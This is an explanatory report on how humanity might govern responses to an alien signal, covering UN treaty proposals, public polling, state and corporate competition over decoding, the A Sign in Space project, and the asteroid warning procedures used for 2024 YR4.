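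The Security Council can impose binding obligations on states, which the General Assembly generally cannot do. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) could veto a reply that every other country wanted. Under Article XV of the treaty, the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so a country that wanted to keep its freedom to reply could decline. It would take effect once a majority of the parties accepted it, which meant fifty-three by Gertz's count of 104 parties.

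Gertz proposes fallbacks in case the UN will not act. The first is a committee run by the few countries with suitable receivers and transmitters, the second a committee under a US agency that reports to the president, and the third one under NASA's planetary protection office. The last is a committee that would continue after a "SETI Congress" modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists, lawyers and others agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Each option is easier to arrange than the one before, but the two US committees would give one government the decision that Gertz wants to take away from a few astronomers.

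He relies mainly on national criminal law for enforcement. He does not expect anybody to go to prison, because the directors and staff of a transmitting station would refuse to take part in a crime. This seems right for a large observatory with many employees and a public funder. Criminal law would be less effective against a wealthy owner of a private dish, and useless against a state that ordered the transmission itself.

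Gertz also argues that the law already forbids sending messages without consultation. He reads Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as requiring international consultations before any experiment that might harm the Earth. The article's duty to consult is narrower, covering activities in outer space that could interfere harmfully with other states' peaceful space activities. Gertz concedes that the treaty doesn't explicitly address activities on the ground, that it has no stated penalties, and that American courts might not let private citizens sue under it. His suggestion that government agencies adopt their own rules is more promising. Without waiting for a treaty, the US communications regulator could ban the transmissions, and the National Science Foundation could keep them off the telescopes it funds.

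### The "Interstellar Diplomacy" treaty

Gertz also wrote the draft treaty described in The Daily Beast's *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T.* The treaty appears in *Interstellar Diplomacy* (Gertz, 2023), published in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society. It has sixteen articles and would apply to alien machines as well as living beings.

The treaty would require anyone who made contact to report it to the UN immediately. A UN committee would vet every message to the aliens, and the full General Assembly would then approve it. The UN could shut down communications if the aliens seemed hostile. If they seemed friendly, their probe or institution would receive the legal rights of a human ambassador. Gertz thus moved the decision from the Security Council to the General Assembly, which has no veto but also lacks the Council's power to compel states. Press accounts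 of the treaty mention no voting threshold or deadline.

Universe Today's *Is Anyone Planning for Diplomacy with an Extraterrestrial Civilization?* describes an arrangement in which signatories would open every SETI, space and astronomy programme to "intrusive inspection" by the others, and American and Chinese scientists would have a right to each other's data. Inspection might reveal a hidden detection. But states might not agree to it, as the Belfer Center maintains that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities. Inspectors looking for alien signals could also learn a good deal about military radars and satellites, which would make agreement harder.

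The experts whom The Daily Beast interviewed were more positive about the idea of a treaty than about its chances. John Traphagan, who studies first contact at the University of Texas, wanted every country to help write it so that the United States could not dominate the drafting. His colleague Ken Wisian doubted that countries would agree to it. Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher, said that the right decision would depend largely on facts about the aliens that nobody has yet, but that people should still prepare for what they can anticipate. Gertz himself compared the task to negotiating climate agreements, which took decades.

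Haramia's distinction bears on the treaty's weakest provision, the power to shut down communications. Nobody can define in advance what would count as a hostile alien, so using that power would depend on someone's judgment. The treaty can settle who makes that judgment but cannot make it easier.

A declaration by the General Assembly would be easier to obtain than a treaty. Michael Bohlander, a professor of criminal law at Durham, discusses this option, which Bilder had also favoured. In *Metalaw*, Bohlander complains of a "democracy deficit" in how SETI researchers make their rules and urges them to seek support from politicians and the public. He thinks governments would almost certainly take control once they learned of a detection, but his evidence about their intentions is thin. An anonymous member of the European Space Agency told him the agency would probably follow the SETI protocols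 and coordinate with the UN. An anonymous US Army officer knew of no plan for first contact but would not be surprised if a classified one existed.

Doubts about the UN go beyond whether states would sign. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) says the world lacks a political structure for making such decisions for humanity. It calls the UN the closest thing to one but finds it hard to have confidence in its leadership as currently constituted. It also concedes that nobody will redesign world politics for the small chance of finding aliens.

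The International Institute of Space Law, which endorsed the 1995 draft, launched a Working Group on SETI and Law in 2024 to study the legal and regulatory side of a detection. According to Garrett and colleagues, the drafters invited space lawyers, including the group's members, to comment on the Declaration in August 2025. The Declaration the Academy adopted in June 2026 still left the consultation procedure to a future agreement.

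### Asking the public

In *SETI and Democracy* (2020), the astrophysicist Peter Hatfield and the legal scholar Leah Trueblood ask what would make a decision about a reply legitimate, and they compare four main ways of making that decision.

- **Scientists** could decide, much as small expert groups chose the contents of the Pioneer plaques and Voyager records. They would understand the signal best. But whether to answer it is partly a question of values, on which their training gives them no special authority.
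- **Politicians** could decide, through the UN or a body created for the purpose. The UN's members differ greatly in how democratic they are, and agreement among them is slow. A new body could move faster, but few people would have heard of it.
- **A referendum** would let everybody vote. Hatfield and Trueblood note that 614 million people voted in India's 2019 general election, so very large votes are possible. They worry more about whether the world's population forms a single political community, and about elites controlling the wording of the question.
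- **A citizens' assembly** would bring together randomly selected people who reflect the wider population, rather like a large jury. It would be an efficient way to consult the public, but most people would have no part in it.

The polling company Survation surveyed 2,000 UK adults for Hatfield and Trueblood on 2–5 September 2019, asking two questions. The first was how humanity should determine its response if scientists received an unambiguous message from a distant planet. Eleven per cent chose a citizens' assembly. Hatfield and Trueblood conclude from the answers that the public is happy for scientists to have a key role.

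The second question was how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on replying. Fifty-six per cent would vote to initiate contact, 13 per cent would vote against it, and 31 per cent chose neither. Answers to both questions varied little with demographic background.

Survation weighted the sample by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes, so the survey is a reasonable guide to British opinion that month. It doesn't directly measure opinion in the rest of the world, which would also have to live with the decision. The survey also took place during the political crisis over Brexit, when many people were unhappy with both Parliament and referendums. Hatfield and Trueblood acknowledge this, and add that the first question separates the options artificially, since people they spoke to in person usually wanted a mixture. Some suggested other methods, such as flipping a coin or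 letting David Attenborough decide.

The size of the majority for contact is less certain than the poll suggests. A 2015 YouGov poll in Britain found 46 per cent in favour of communicating with aliens and 33 per cent against. Hatfield and Trueblood call the two results consistent. Supporters did outnumber opponents in both, but by 13 percentage points in the YouGov poll and 43 in the other. The wording differed, and people may feel differently about an actual message than about aliens in general. Neither poll described the senders, and a real signal might change many minds in either direction.

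Hatfield and Trueblood recommend that scientists lead the process, nominated by "jurisdictions" such as the global north and south rather than individual countries. Polls and citizens' assemblies would give the public a say, and elected politicians who specialise in science would ideally take part. This mixture reflects what people told them, but Hatfield and Trueblood do not define the jurisdictions or explain what happens if the scientists and the public disagree.

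They also treat COVID-19 as a rough rehearsal for contact. In Britain, scientists advised, but politicians kept the power to impose lockdowns, and few people demanded that the public make those decisions directly. This fits Bohlander's prediction that governments would take charge. The comparison is imperfect because governments already had legal powers to deal with epidemics and must make decisions within days during a pandemic.

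### What a procedure would have to specify

A usable procedure has to specify who convenes the talks, who votes, what majority is enough, how long the participants have, and what happens to anyone who ignores the result. The table shows how much of this each proposal specifies.

| | 1995 draft | Gertz, 2016 | Gertz, 2023 | Hatfield and Trueblood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | COPUOS, if a member state raises the subject | A standing committee | The UN, after a compulsory report of contact | Not specified |
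| Who decides | General Assembly | Apparently the Security Council | General Assembly, after a committee vets the message | Scientists lead, with public consultation |
| Majority | Consensus sought in COPUOS, none set for the Assembly | None set, but the Council's veto would apply | None in press accounts | None |
| Time limit | None | None | None in press accounts | None |
| If someone ignores it | States refuse to cooperate | Criminal penalties under national law | Inspections to detect breaches | Not specified |

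In 1996, any of sixty-three governments could have raised the subject, but each waited for another, which shows why the first item matters. A procedure could prevent this by starting the talks automatically when the Secretary-General receives notice of a confirmed detection. This would need no new institution, only a commitment to use the Secretary-General's existing power to propose items for the General Assembly's agenda.

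Choosing the voters is harder, because every method favours somebody. One vote per state gives Tuvalu as much influence as India. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. If only countries with powerful transmitters voted, the decision would be easier to enforce, but most of humanity would have no say. A high threshold for sending a reply protects against a rash one but lets a few states silence everyone else, so the majority required should depend on which of these people fear more.

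None of the proposals has a known deadline for the decision, and a single deadline would not suit every case. Universe Today suggests that a quick response might be especially important if the signal comes from far away. But if the aim is simply to shorten the exchange, speed matters less for a distant signal, because a year of talks adds proportionally less to a longer wait. A probe in the solar system could converse almost in real time. *Public Communication in Close-Up Contact* objects that the sequence of COPUOS followed by the General Assembly "does not fit the probe detection scenario at all", and it is right that months of committee meetings would be a poor way to answer a probe. A procedure could have a slow track for distant signals and a fast one for probes, with a small group authorised in advance to handle the first exchanges.

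Any time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it expires without a decision. The 2026 Declaration's no-reply rule makes silence the default and sets no end date. States could instead agree to vote again every ten years, so a deadlock would not settle the matter permanently.

Nobody can recall a message once it has been sent, so penalties can only deter senders. Controls on transmitters would do more. The 1995 draft and Gertz's agency rules both lean towards such controls, and observatories could adopt them now by refusing to transmit towards a confirmed source without authorisation. A government determined to answer on its own could still do so, and none of the proposals has a convincing way to stop it.

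## Competition among states and companies for a detected signal

A government that was willing to answer an alien signal on its own might also try to stop other governments from hearing it. Ken Wisian and John Traphagan of the University of Texas raised this danger in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020). They think the history of international relations suggests that merely detecting a signal carries a real risk, although they write that most people in the debate consider it negligible because listening does not alert anyone to our presence. In their scenario, the danger comes from how states treat one another, even if the aliens do nothing harmful.

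### The case for guarding telescopes

Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, summarised the argument for a general audience. Wisian (2020), in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, and the paper itself reason roughly as follows:

1. A message from an older civilisation might contain science far ahead of ours. Even knowledge that the senders thought trivial could let one country dominate the world if no other country had it.
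2. Exchanging messages with another star takes a large radio observatory and specialised staff. Wisian supposes that about a dozen such places exist, far fewer than the sites that US-led forces decided to destroy in Iraq during the Gulf Wars. A superpower might therefore think that it could keep its own access and cut off everyone else's.
3. Other states would expect this. Even a government with no wish to monopolise contact could fear that a rival had one, and act first.
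4. Law would not restrain them. Wisian and Traphagan think that states follow realpolitik, the view that power obeys only greater power, when they believe vital interests are at stake. A protocol written by scientists, they add, "is unlikely to be of any concern at all".
5. The result could be espionage, proxy wars or, in Wisian's phrase, "the first information-driven world war".

The argument is hard to dismiss because its third step requires only that states believe they could obtain a monopoly. They could fight over it even if none of them could ever have obtained it.

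Wisian and Traphagan therefore want observatories to learn from the security at nuclear power plants and biological weapons laboratories. They recommend guarded perimeters, protection for researchers and their families, and closer ties with the police. In his summary, Wisian also asks for binding treaties on first contact, which he calls "admittedly a long-shot", and for SETI facilities that several countries would run jointly. Each partner would receive the data without interruption, and staff from different countries would share the chain of command.

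### Why a monopoly would probably fail

The main reply to Wisian and Traphagan is *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), by the astronomer Wright, the philosopher Haramia and the lawyer Swiney. They accept that a state might behave as Wisian and Traphagan fear, but they list nine conditions that the contact would have to meet. The signal must come from one of the nearest stars, and it must be a communication, intelligible and full of information. It must be strong enough to carry that information but too weak for any but the largest telescopes to receive. A few exchanges must be enough to learn new physics. That physics must be powerful enough to yield a dominating technology, yet simple enough for us to understand and use quickly.

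Wright and his co-authors' best point is that a state would struggle to monopolize a signal by controlling large radio observatories. These are expensive because astronomers want to point them almost anywhere and observe at many frequencies. Once people know a signal's direction and frequency, they need only one narrowband receiver and a dish that can follow one point in the sky. Many satellite dishes would do, and engineers could combine several to match the sensitivity of a big telescope. They put the cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. A superpower could perhaps destroy a dozen observatories, but to deny everyone else the signal it would have to shut down much of the satellite communications industry. Wright and his co-authors allow a partial exception for extremely short laser pulses, because suitable detectors might be scarce for a while.

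Distance would also weaken a monopoly on conversation. Most of the stars that SETI researchers search are at least 200 light years away, so a government that sent a message to one would wait at least four centuries for an answer. Even if the signal came from the nearest star, rivals would have years to build their own transmitters and receivers. The delay would matter little if the first message already contained everything useful, since nobody would then need a conversation.

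Wright and colleagues doubt that a country could quickly make use of an alien message. Medieval scholars could not have understood a textbook on nuclear weapons, and they had no industry to build what it described. A hint from aliens would help a country only if its scientists were already close to the same discovery, and in that case scientists elsewhere would probably be close too. A country with an alien weapon would still have to fear its rivals' nuclear missiles.

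They make an exception for fields in which people are already making progress, such as fusion power and advanced artificial intelligence, where a few insights might give the recipients "profound and lasting advantages". They are reassured by how countries have handled such technologies so far, and cite ITER, a fusion project whose members, including the United States and China, are required by treaty to share results and intellectual property. ITER is a fair precedent for fusion, but they offer no equivalent for AI.

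They also question whether a state would hide a detection. States pursue prestige and influence as well as power, and a government that hid the discovery of alien life would give up the credit for one of the greatest findings in history. This is a good reason to expect an announcement but a weaker reason to expect full disclosure, because a government could announce the signal, take the credit, and keep quiet about anything useful its analysts found in it.

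### Guards, openness and mistaken beliefs

What remains is the danger that leaders believe in a monopoly anyway. A simple inequality shows why the two sides recommend such different remedies. Suppose that a state could prevent a rival's monopoly by seizing or sabotaging the rival's facilities. It has a reason to do so if

qL > c

where q is the probability it assigns to the rival's gaining a monopoly, L is what it would then lose, and c is the cost of acting. With invented figures of $10 trillion for L and $150 billion for c, a state that puts q at 1 per cent holds back, because its expected loss is only $100 billion.

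Guards and fences raise c. If they doubled it to $300 billion, the state would hold back until q passed 3 per cent. But Wright and colleagues argue that guards would also raise q, because outsiders who saw a newly fortified observatory might conclude that its astronomers had found something. If q rose to 4 per cent, the expected loss would be $400 billion, which is more than c, so the guards would have provoked an attack.

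Security would also be impractical, because thousands of commercial and scientific sites could receive a known signal and nobody could protect them all as if they were nuclear plants. Observatories contain only information, not dangerous material that can be locked up, and spies obtained even the secrets of nuclear weapons within a few years. Strict secrecy might end the search, since most SETI programmes depend on astronomers, funders and telescopes from several countries.

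Wright and colleagues would lower q instead. They propose that searchers publish raw data as soon as technically possible, without any political intermediary, as Breakthrough Listen largely does. Other astronomers would then notice if a programme suddenly stopped publishing. Governments could exchange researchers so that each had people it trusted inside the others' programmes, and could agree to binding rules on open access. The Antarctic Treaty lets its parties inspect one another's stations. Scientists should also explain to officials, before any detection, why nobody could keep a signal to themselves.

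Wright and colleagues propose openness as a remedy, but it can reassure people only about the programmes that practise it. They describe Russian and Chinese searches as partial exceptions to the field's collaborative habits, and concede that less collaborative states may be the most likely to act on realpolitik. Openness would therefore do little to reassure people about the states they had most reason to suspect. The remedy does not depend entirely on trust, though, because a government that doubted a rival's account of a lasting signal could point its own dish at the source.

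The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both think a mistaken belief in a monopoly could start a conflict, and neither expects the existing protocols to stop a determined state. Both want to protect the scientists, whom Wright and colleagues expect to face harassment and perhaps attacks. Wisian also wants partner countries to share data, which is close to what his critics propose. They disagree mainly about fortifying observatories, where the critics have the better case.

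### A signal that many could exploit

Garrett, the chairman of the Academy's SETI Committee, thinks this exchange overlooked a different kind of competition. In his 2026 paper *Beyond the Beacon*, he considers an information-rich signal with recoverable content, such as data, images or instructions for a machine, whereas a beacon shows only that a transmitter exists. He agrees that no state could easily monopolise a channel to the aliens, but many countries and companies could record the same signal and still compete to be first to decode and use it.

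The debate has so far focused on governments, and Garrett mainly adds the private sector. Some large companies have the computing power, AI systems, signal-processing experts and data centres to work on a message, and some have networks of ground stations that could receive one. A fragment about energy, materials or computation might seem extremely valuable to them. These companies are not parties to the Declaration and would have no duty to disclose what they learned.

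The Declaration's rules on sharing data would be of little help, even if every discoverer followed them, because they cover only the people who make a detection. A company that deciphered the published recording would not be bound by them, and could keep the meaning to itself while its competitors studied the same recording.

The answer might be worth nothing. The example of the medieval scholars applies to companies as much as to states, and Garrett offers no evidence that alien engineering would be usable. But his argument, like Wisian and Traphagan's, requires only a widespread belief that it might be, because a company may spend a lot on a small chance of a very large profit.

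Astronomers might not recognise such a signal at first. They could announce a plain narrowband tone and only later, with more sensitive equipment, find a weaker, broader component beside it. They might then notice regular structure, recover a sequence of symbols, and eventually make sense of them. By then, other observatories that had helped verify the signal would have its coordinates and probably their own recordings. Garrett concludes that the practical problem is how to recognise and communicate the moment when a signal turns out to have content, not how to control access to it.

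A race to decode a detected signal would reward speed over care. Machine-learning systems can already recognise how a radio signal is modulated, but working out what a message means is a different task. A model trained only on human languages, mathematics and pictures may produce a fluent reading that reflects its training more than the signal. Such mistakes would be harder to catch if rivals kept their methods secret, and fabricated translations would circulate alongside the honest errors. Scientists could test any claims a message made about nature, though this might take years.

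The content could also be dangerous. Garrett mentions Michael Hippke and John Learned's argument that nobody can certify a complex message as harmless, but he does not conclude that people should leave a message unread. His more immediate worries are that people will act on a wrong translation or run instructions they do not understand.

### A Sign in Space

An art project called "A Sign in Space" has given people some practice at decoding. The media artist Daniela de Paulis, a member of the Academy's SETI Committee, began work on it in 2019. She and two collaborators, a computer scientist and an astronomer, spent two years composing a message from an imaginary civilisation and told nobody else exactly what it contained. Controllers in Darmstadt sent the message to the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a European spacecraft circling Mars, on 10 May 2023 (ESA, 2023). The spacecraft stored it and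 transmitted it to Earth on 24 May.

The transmission lasted thirty minutes. Shuch and DePaulis's interview *A Sign in Space* lists five antennas that picked it up, in West Virginia, California, Italy, the Azores and Germany. The organisers then reduced the size of the data and put them online, according to Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone*.

About two million people downloaded the signal in the first week. Some 5,000 gathered on the chat platform Discord, where 200 to 300 were active at any hour. Within ten days, several of them had extracted the message from the raw radio data, a picture of white dots on a black background. Participants called it Starmap and tried reading it as braille, Morse code, three-dimensional shapes and origami, among hundreds of other ideas.

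Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer in the United States, and his daughter Keli provided the solution on 7 June 2024. After running simulations for days, they had found a diagram of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Decoding the picture took about thirty-seven times as long as extracting it. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) leaves the picture's meaning open, asking whether it might be a peaceful message or "a recipe for destruction".

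The project gives some support to the case for open data, because the two people who solved the puzzle belonged to no observatory or government agency, and a closed team would probably never have thought to ask them. But the project did not test whether discoverers would release a real signal, because de Paulis wrote the release into the scenario. It also did not recreate the incentives of a race, since everyone knew that humans had composed the message and nobody could expect to build anything from it.

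Even so, Garrett reports that the public data attracted commercial interest, which the project took steps to pre-empt. He does not say which companies were interested, what they wanted or what steps the project took. This is weak evidence of how firms would treat a real message, but it suggests that some would look for ways to profit before one was detected.

The Chaffins sent their answer to de Paulis. If they had worked for a company that hoped to profit from it, they could have kept it secret while thousands of people on Discord went on trying to decode the message. The year it took them is also a poor guide to how long decoding would take now. Garrett acknowledges that large language models and related systems could make it easier, in which case the companies with the best models would have an advantage over volunteers.

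### Openness when nobody can take it back

Garrett still wants openness to be the default and writes that "the risks of secrecy exceed the risks of disclosure". Open data let other people catch instrument faults, interference and wishful interpretations, and give the public a reason to believe the result. He grants that nobody can recall content once people have copied it, and that the discoverers may have to decide whether to release it before they understand its value or dangers. He sees these as reasons to plan the release carefully, and suggests learning from the rules for dual-use research, or research that can be used for good or harm.

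Garrett's position is sound for a signal that keeps repeating. Withholding the recording would protect very little if anyone with a suitable dish could make another, and it would feed the suspicions that Wright and colleagues describe. The case is harder if the signal comes only once, as the Wow! signal apparently did. The discoverers might then have the only recording, so they would have a real choice between publishing it and keeping it secret. Garrett's paper gives no separate advice for this case.

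He declares his leading role in the 2026 Declaration as a competing interest, yet he describes openness as "a norm that binds only those who choose to observe it" and acknowledges that no protocol can compel a state or a corporation to be open. He aims, more modestly, for the open scientific record to become the reference against which people judge other claims. That record could expose a false translation, but it would not help if a company never published a correct one.

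Garrett proposes no new rules and ends with open questions, such as what evidence should count in judging whether an AI system has decoded a message. Some of these are hard to answer without a signal, because the right precautions depend on what it contains. Others could be addressed now. For example, a company with ground stations could promise to report any signal it receives and publish whatever it decodes, without knowing anything about the senders.

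### The likeness to AI competition

Garrett compares this contest to the one over advanced AI, a familiar example of a powerful information technology attracting both national and corporate interest. In both contests, states and companies pursue something whose value they can only estimate, the first to succeed may gain a great deal, and each has to guess how far ahead the others are. Even a false rumour of a rival's breakthrough can speed everyone up. Companies also largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

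The analogy between a signal and an AI model fails on the point Wright and colleagues rely on most, which is that many people can receive the same signal. A developer can keep a model's weights private. These are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model behaves. Until the developer releases them or somebody steals them, they may exist only on machines the developer controls.

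Guarding a data centre makes much more sense than guarding a radio telescope. Rivals can record a signal that reaches half the planet without entering the observatory that found it, whereas good security around a data centre can keep a model out of other hands, at least for a time. Publication also has a larger effect for AI. Astronomers who publish a repeating signal mostly save others the trouble of recording it, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone a capability that many could not have built.

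Openness may also be less calming for AI than for a signal. Wright and colleagues recommend telling officials the truth about a signal because they think officials would be reassured to learn that no country could keep it to itself for long. An AI developer, however, might have a large lead, and a government that learned of a rival's lead might become more willing to sabotage the rival. Honest disclosure would therefore lower q in the inequality for a signal but could raise it for AI.

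AI developers can publish test results, or let outsiders examine a model on the developer's own computers, without releasing the weights. The discoverers of an information-rich signal would have no similar option, because the recording that others would need to confirm the signal is real also contains the message.

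## Asteroid warnings, a plan for a hazard that exists

Like contact with aliens, asteroid impacts are rare and could concern everyone, and governments discuss both in COPUOS. But asteroids have struck before. On 15 February 2013, one about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. If SETI's plans are thin only because nobody has found an alien, asteroid plans should be fuller at every stage, including deciding what to do.

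### Two bodies and three thresholds

The asteroid plans took a long time too. A UN space conference in 1999 led to an expert team on near-Earth objects, which finished its recommendations in December 2012 (Action Team on Near-Earth Objects, *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013*, 2012). A COPUOS subcommittee was meeting to discuss them when the Chelyabinsk asteroid exploded in February 2013, so the explosion may have helped the proposals but did not prompt them. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in December 2013, and two new bodies began work in 2014.

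The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories, specialists who calculate orbits, and some amateur astronomers. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is made up of space agencies and chaired by ESA. It would recommend missions to study or deflect an asteroid. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is SMPAG's secretariat.

In February 2017 the two bodies agreed when each should act. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017) lists the thresholds:

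| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

They chose 1 per cent as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground because a spacecraft may need decades of lead time, while local authorities can do little until they know roughly where the asteroid might fall. The 20-metre limit is a response to Chelyabinsk, where an asteroid of that size did more damage than experts had expected.

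Astronomers usually know only an asteroid's brightness at first, and a dark asteroid must be larger than a pale one to look equally bright. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* therefore gives a brightness to use in place of each size limit. For the 50-metre limit, it assumes a very dark surface, which errs on the side of acting.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

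Nobody had used the thresholds outside an exercise until January 2025. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel then working temporarily at NASA, reconstructed what happened from interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails.

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Software added it to a list of objects to check, other telescopes confirmed it within hours, and the clearing house for asteroid positions named it automatically. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and an Italian group called NEODyS, each calculated about a 0.05 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

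Further observations usually bring such a figure down, but this one rose for seven weeks. A simplified model explains why. Suppose that on the day in question the asteroid could be anywhere along a line of length L, with every point equally likely, and that the line crosses the Earth, whose diameter is d. The chance of impact is then

p = d/L

With the Earth's diameter d at 12,700 kilometres, the impact probability p is 1 per cent when the line of the asteroid's possible positions is 1.27 million kilometres long, and 3.1 per cent when it is about 410,000. Better observations shorten the line, so p rises as long as the Earth is on it. If the asteroid is going to miss, the line eventually becomes short enough to exclude the Earth, and p falls towards zero. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, used simulations to estimate a 70 per cent chance that p would pass 1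 per cent.

On 27 January 2025, all three impact-monitoring centres agreed that the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth had reached 1 per cent. That raised it to level 3 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10, much as the Rio Scale rates claimed detections of aliens. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, gave a 1.3 per cent chance of impact, a size of 40 to 90 metres, and possible blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. The next day, the Office for Outer Space Affairs notified all UN member states, the first time it had sent them such a warning.

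NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, when ESA's was 2.8 per cent and NEODyS's was 2.3 per cent. Two days later, NASA's estimate was well below 1 per cent. In its closing notice on 24 February, IAWN (2025) put the chance at 0.004 per cent and reported no significant risk to the Earth for the next century.

The asteroid could still have hit the Moon, and by June 2025 the chance of that was 4.3 per cent. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, it was widely assumed that nobody would see the asteroid again until 2028. But astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it, and those observations ruled out a lunar impact. NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026)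 gives an uncertainty of 800 kilometres either way.

### What ran by itself and what people decided

| Date | Step | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | Listing, naming and first impact calculations | Automatic, though staff checked the probability before posting it |
| 29–31 December | Rise to level 1 on the Torino Scale | An analyst confirmed the calculation, then alerted NASA's planetary defence office |
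| 27 January | Agreement that the chance exceeds 1% | Analysts at three centres compared results and judged which observations to trust |
| 29 January | Formal notice | The threshold required it, but a senior NASA official gave the go-ahead and IAWN's committee agreed the wording |
| 30 January | Circular to UN member states | Followed from the notice under an existing arrangement |
| 5–6 February | Mission planning | SMPAG considered its threshold and decided to wait |
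| 24 February | All-clear | Required by a rule that IAWN had adopted on 4 February |

NASA's policy gives its planetary defence office broad discretion over when to send the required notices. In this case the office took two days. A new US administration had taken office a week earlier, and some of its officials did not know the procedure. The notices might have taken longer if officials had also had to decide whether a 1 per cent chance warranted them.

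IAWN (2025) also decided in advance, on 4 February, that it would issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April.

SMPAG had more discretion. According to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), members considered the threshold and concluded that it was too early to act. The size estimate of 40 to 90 metres left doubt about whether the asteroid exceeded 50 metres. According to Borzych, however, NASA and the other agencies waited because they treated the thresholds as guidance and reasoned that a delay until late April or May would lose little time and bring much better data.

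They were right about the data, but the delay might have mattered if the danger had persisted. NASA engineers later found that a reconnaissance mission could in theory have launched in December 2025, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that nobody could currently prepare one so quickly. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) is more critical, describing what the public saw as "the activation of a plan to make a plan", with no one clearly responsible for protective action. It adds that a Chinese state agency reportedly advertised for experts to join its own planetary defence task force.

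The procedure also lacked an automatic early alert for radar astronomers. Radar can measure an asteroid's path very precisely, but NASA's Goldstone radar could have reached 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December. Lance Benner, one of the radar astronomers, thinks that if the Arecibo radar had not been wrecked in 2020, its measurements would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on. NASA and its partners tested an automatic alert the following April, when another asteroid briefly reached level 1. The blc1 team had likewise used its false alarm to write a better checklist.

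### Five points of comparison with SETI

| | Asteroids | SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A chance of impact above 1% and a size above 10 metres | Other investigators agree, and the discoverers judge the certainty credible |
| Named recipient | SMPAG's chair and a UN programme officer, whose office tells all member states | The UN Secretary-General, a list of other bodies, scientists and the public |
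| Budget | Governments fund surveys and a NASA office, but the working groups depend on their members | Private donors and observatories fund searches, and nobody has to fund what follows a detection |
| Rehearsals | Regular exercises with invented asteroids | False alarms and one art project |
| Who decides on a response | Unsettled | Unsettled |

IAWN warns governments when the chance of impact is still only 1 per cent, whereas SETI discoverers notify the Secretary-General only once they are sure. Asteroid astronomers can warn early because they work in public from the start. The three centres had posted their estimates for 2024 YR4 online weeks before the notice, so there was nothing to leak. A newspaper still misreported the possible impact sites, redrawing an amateur's map to include several more countries, and some smaller papers copied it. SETI could adopt early warning but probably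 not the 1 per cent threshold, since even blc1 fell well short of it.

After an asteroid warning, SMPAG has to consider a mission and the UN office has to inform every government. The SETI Declaration names a more senior recipient, the UN Secretary-General, but gives the Secretary-General no task, and the procedure for consulting on a reply is still missing. Member states could ask the same UN office to forward any SETI notice to all of them, and they could arrange this without a treaty and before any detection.

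The two fields differ less in funding than one might expect. Governments pay for the telescopes that find asteroids and for the officials who issue warnings, but international work has less money. Funding for the coordinator of SMPAG's legal group ran out in August 2024, and six months later the chair was still looking for more. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records a request for money or staff to support the UN's 2029 year of asteroid awareness, which needs about half of one person's time.

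Asteroid planning differs most from SETI planning in its rehearsals. Neither SETI's false alarms nor A Sign in Space gave governments any practice. From August 2024, SMPAG's members met weekly to plan missions against an invented asteroid that might strike on 24 April 2041. *Overall results of the SMPAG work package on mission scenarios definition* (Cano, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario. Members split the work into six packages, covering subjects such as spacecraft design, costs and communication. The real asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared during the exercise, which may be why NASA's emails about it included the sentence "This is not an exercise." According to SMPAG's *Summary of Ad Hoc Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the exercise ended with some of the work unfinished, partly because members were doing it on top of their regular jobs. For the next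 exercise, in 2027, IAWN's committee has discussed a chance of impact above 10 per cent, so that emergency services would have to take part.

### Who may authorise a deflection

SMPAG can recommend a mission but cannot order one. *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (Byers, Boley and Hook, 2023) argues that the question of who decides could affect the outcome of an emergency more than the choice of mission.

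The places asteroid 2024 YR4 might have hit lay across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. Most of the countries able to attempt a deflection were elsewhere. A push that was too weak could have moved the point of impact from one country to another, so those attempting it might have endangered some people while trying to protect others.

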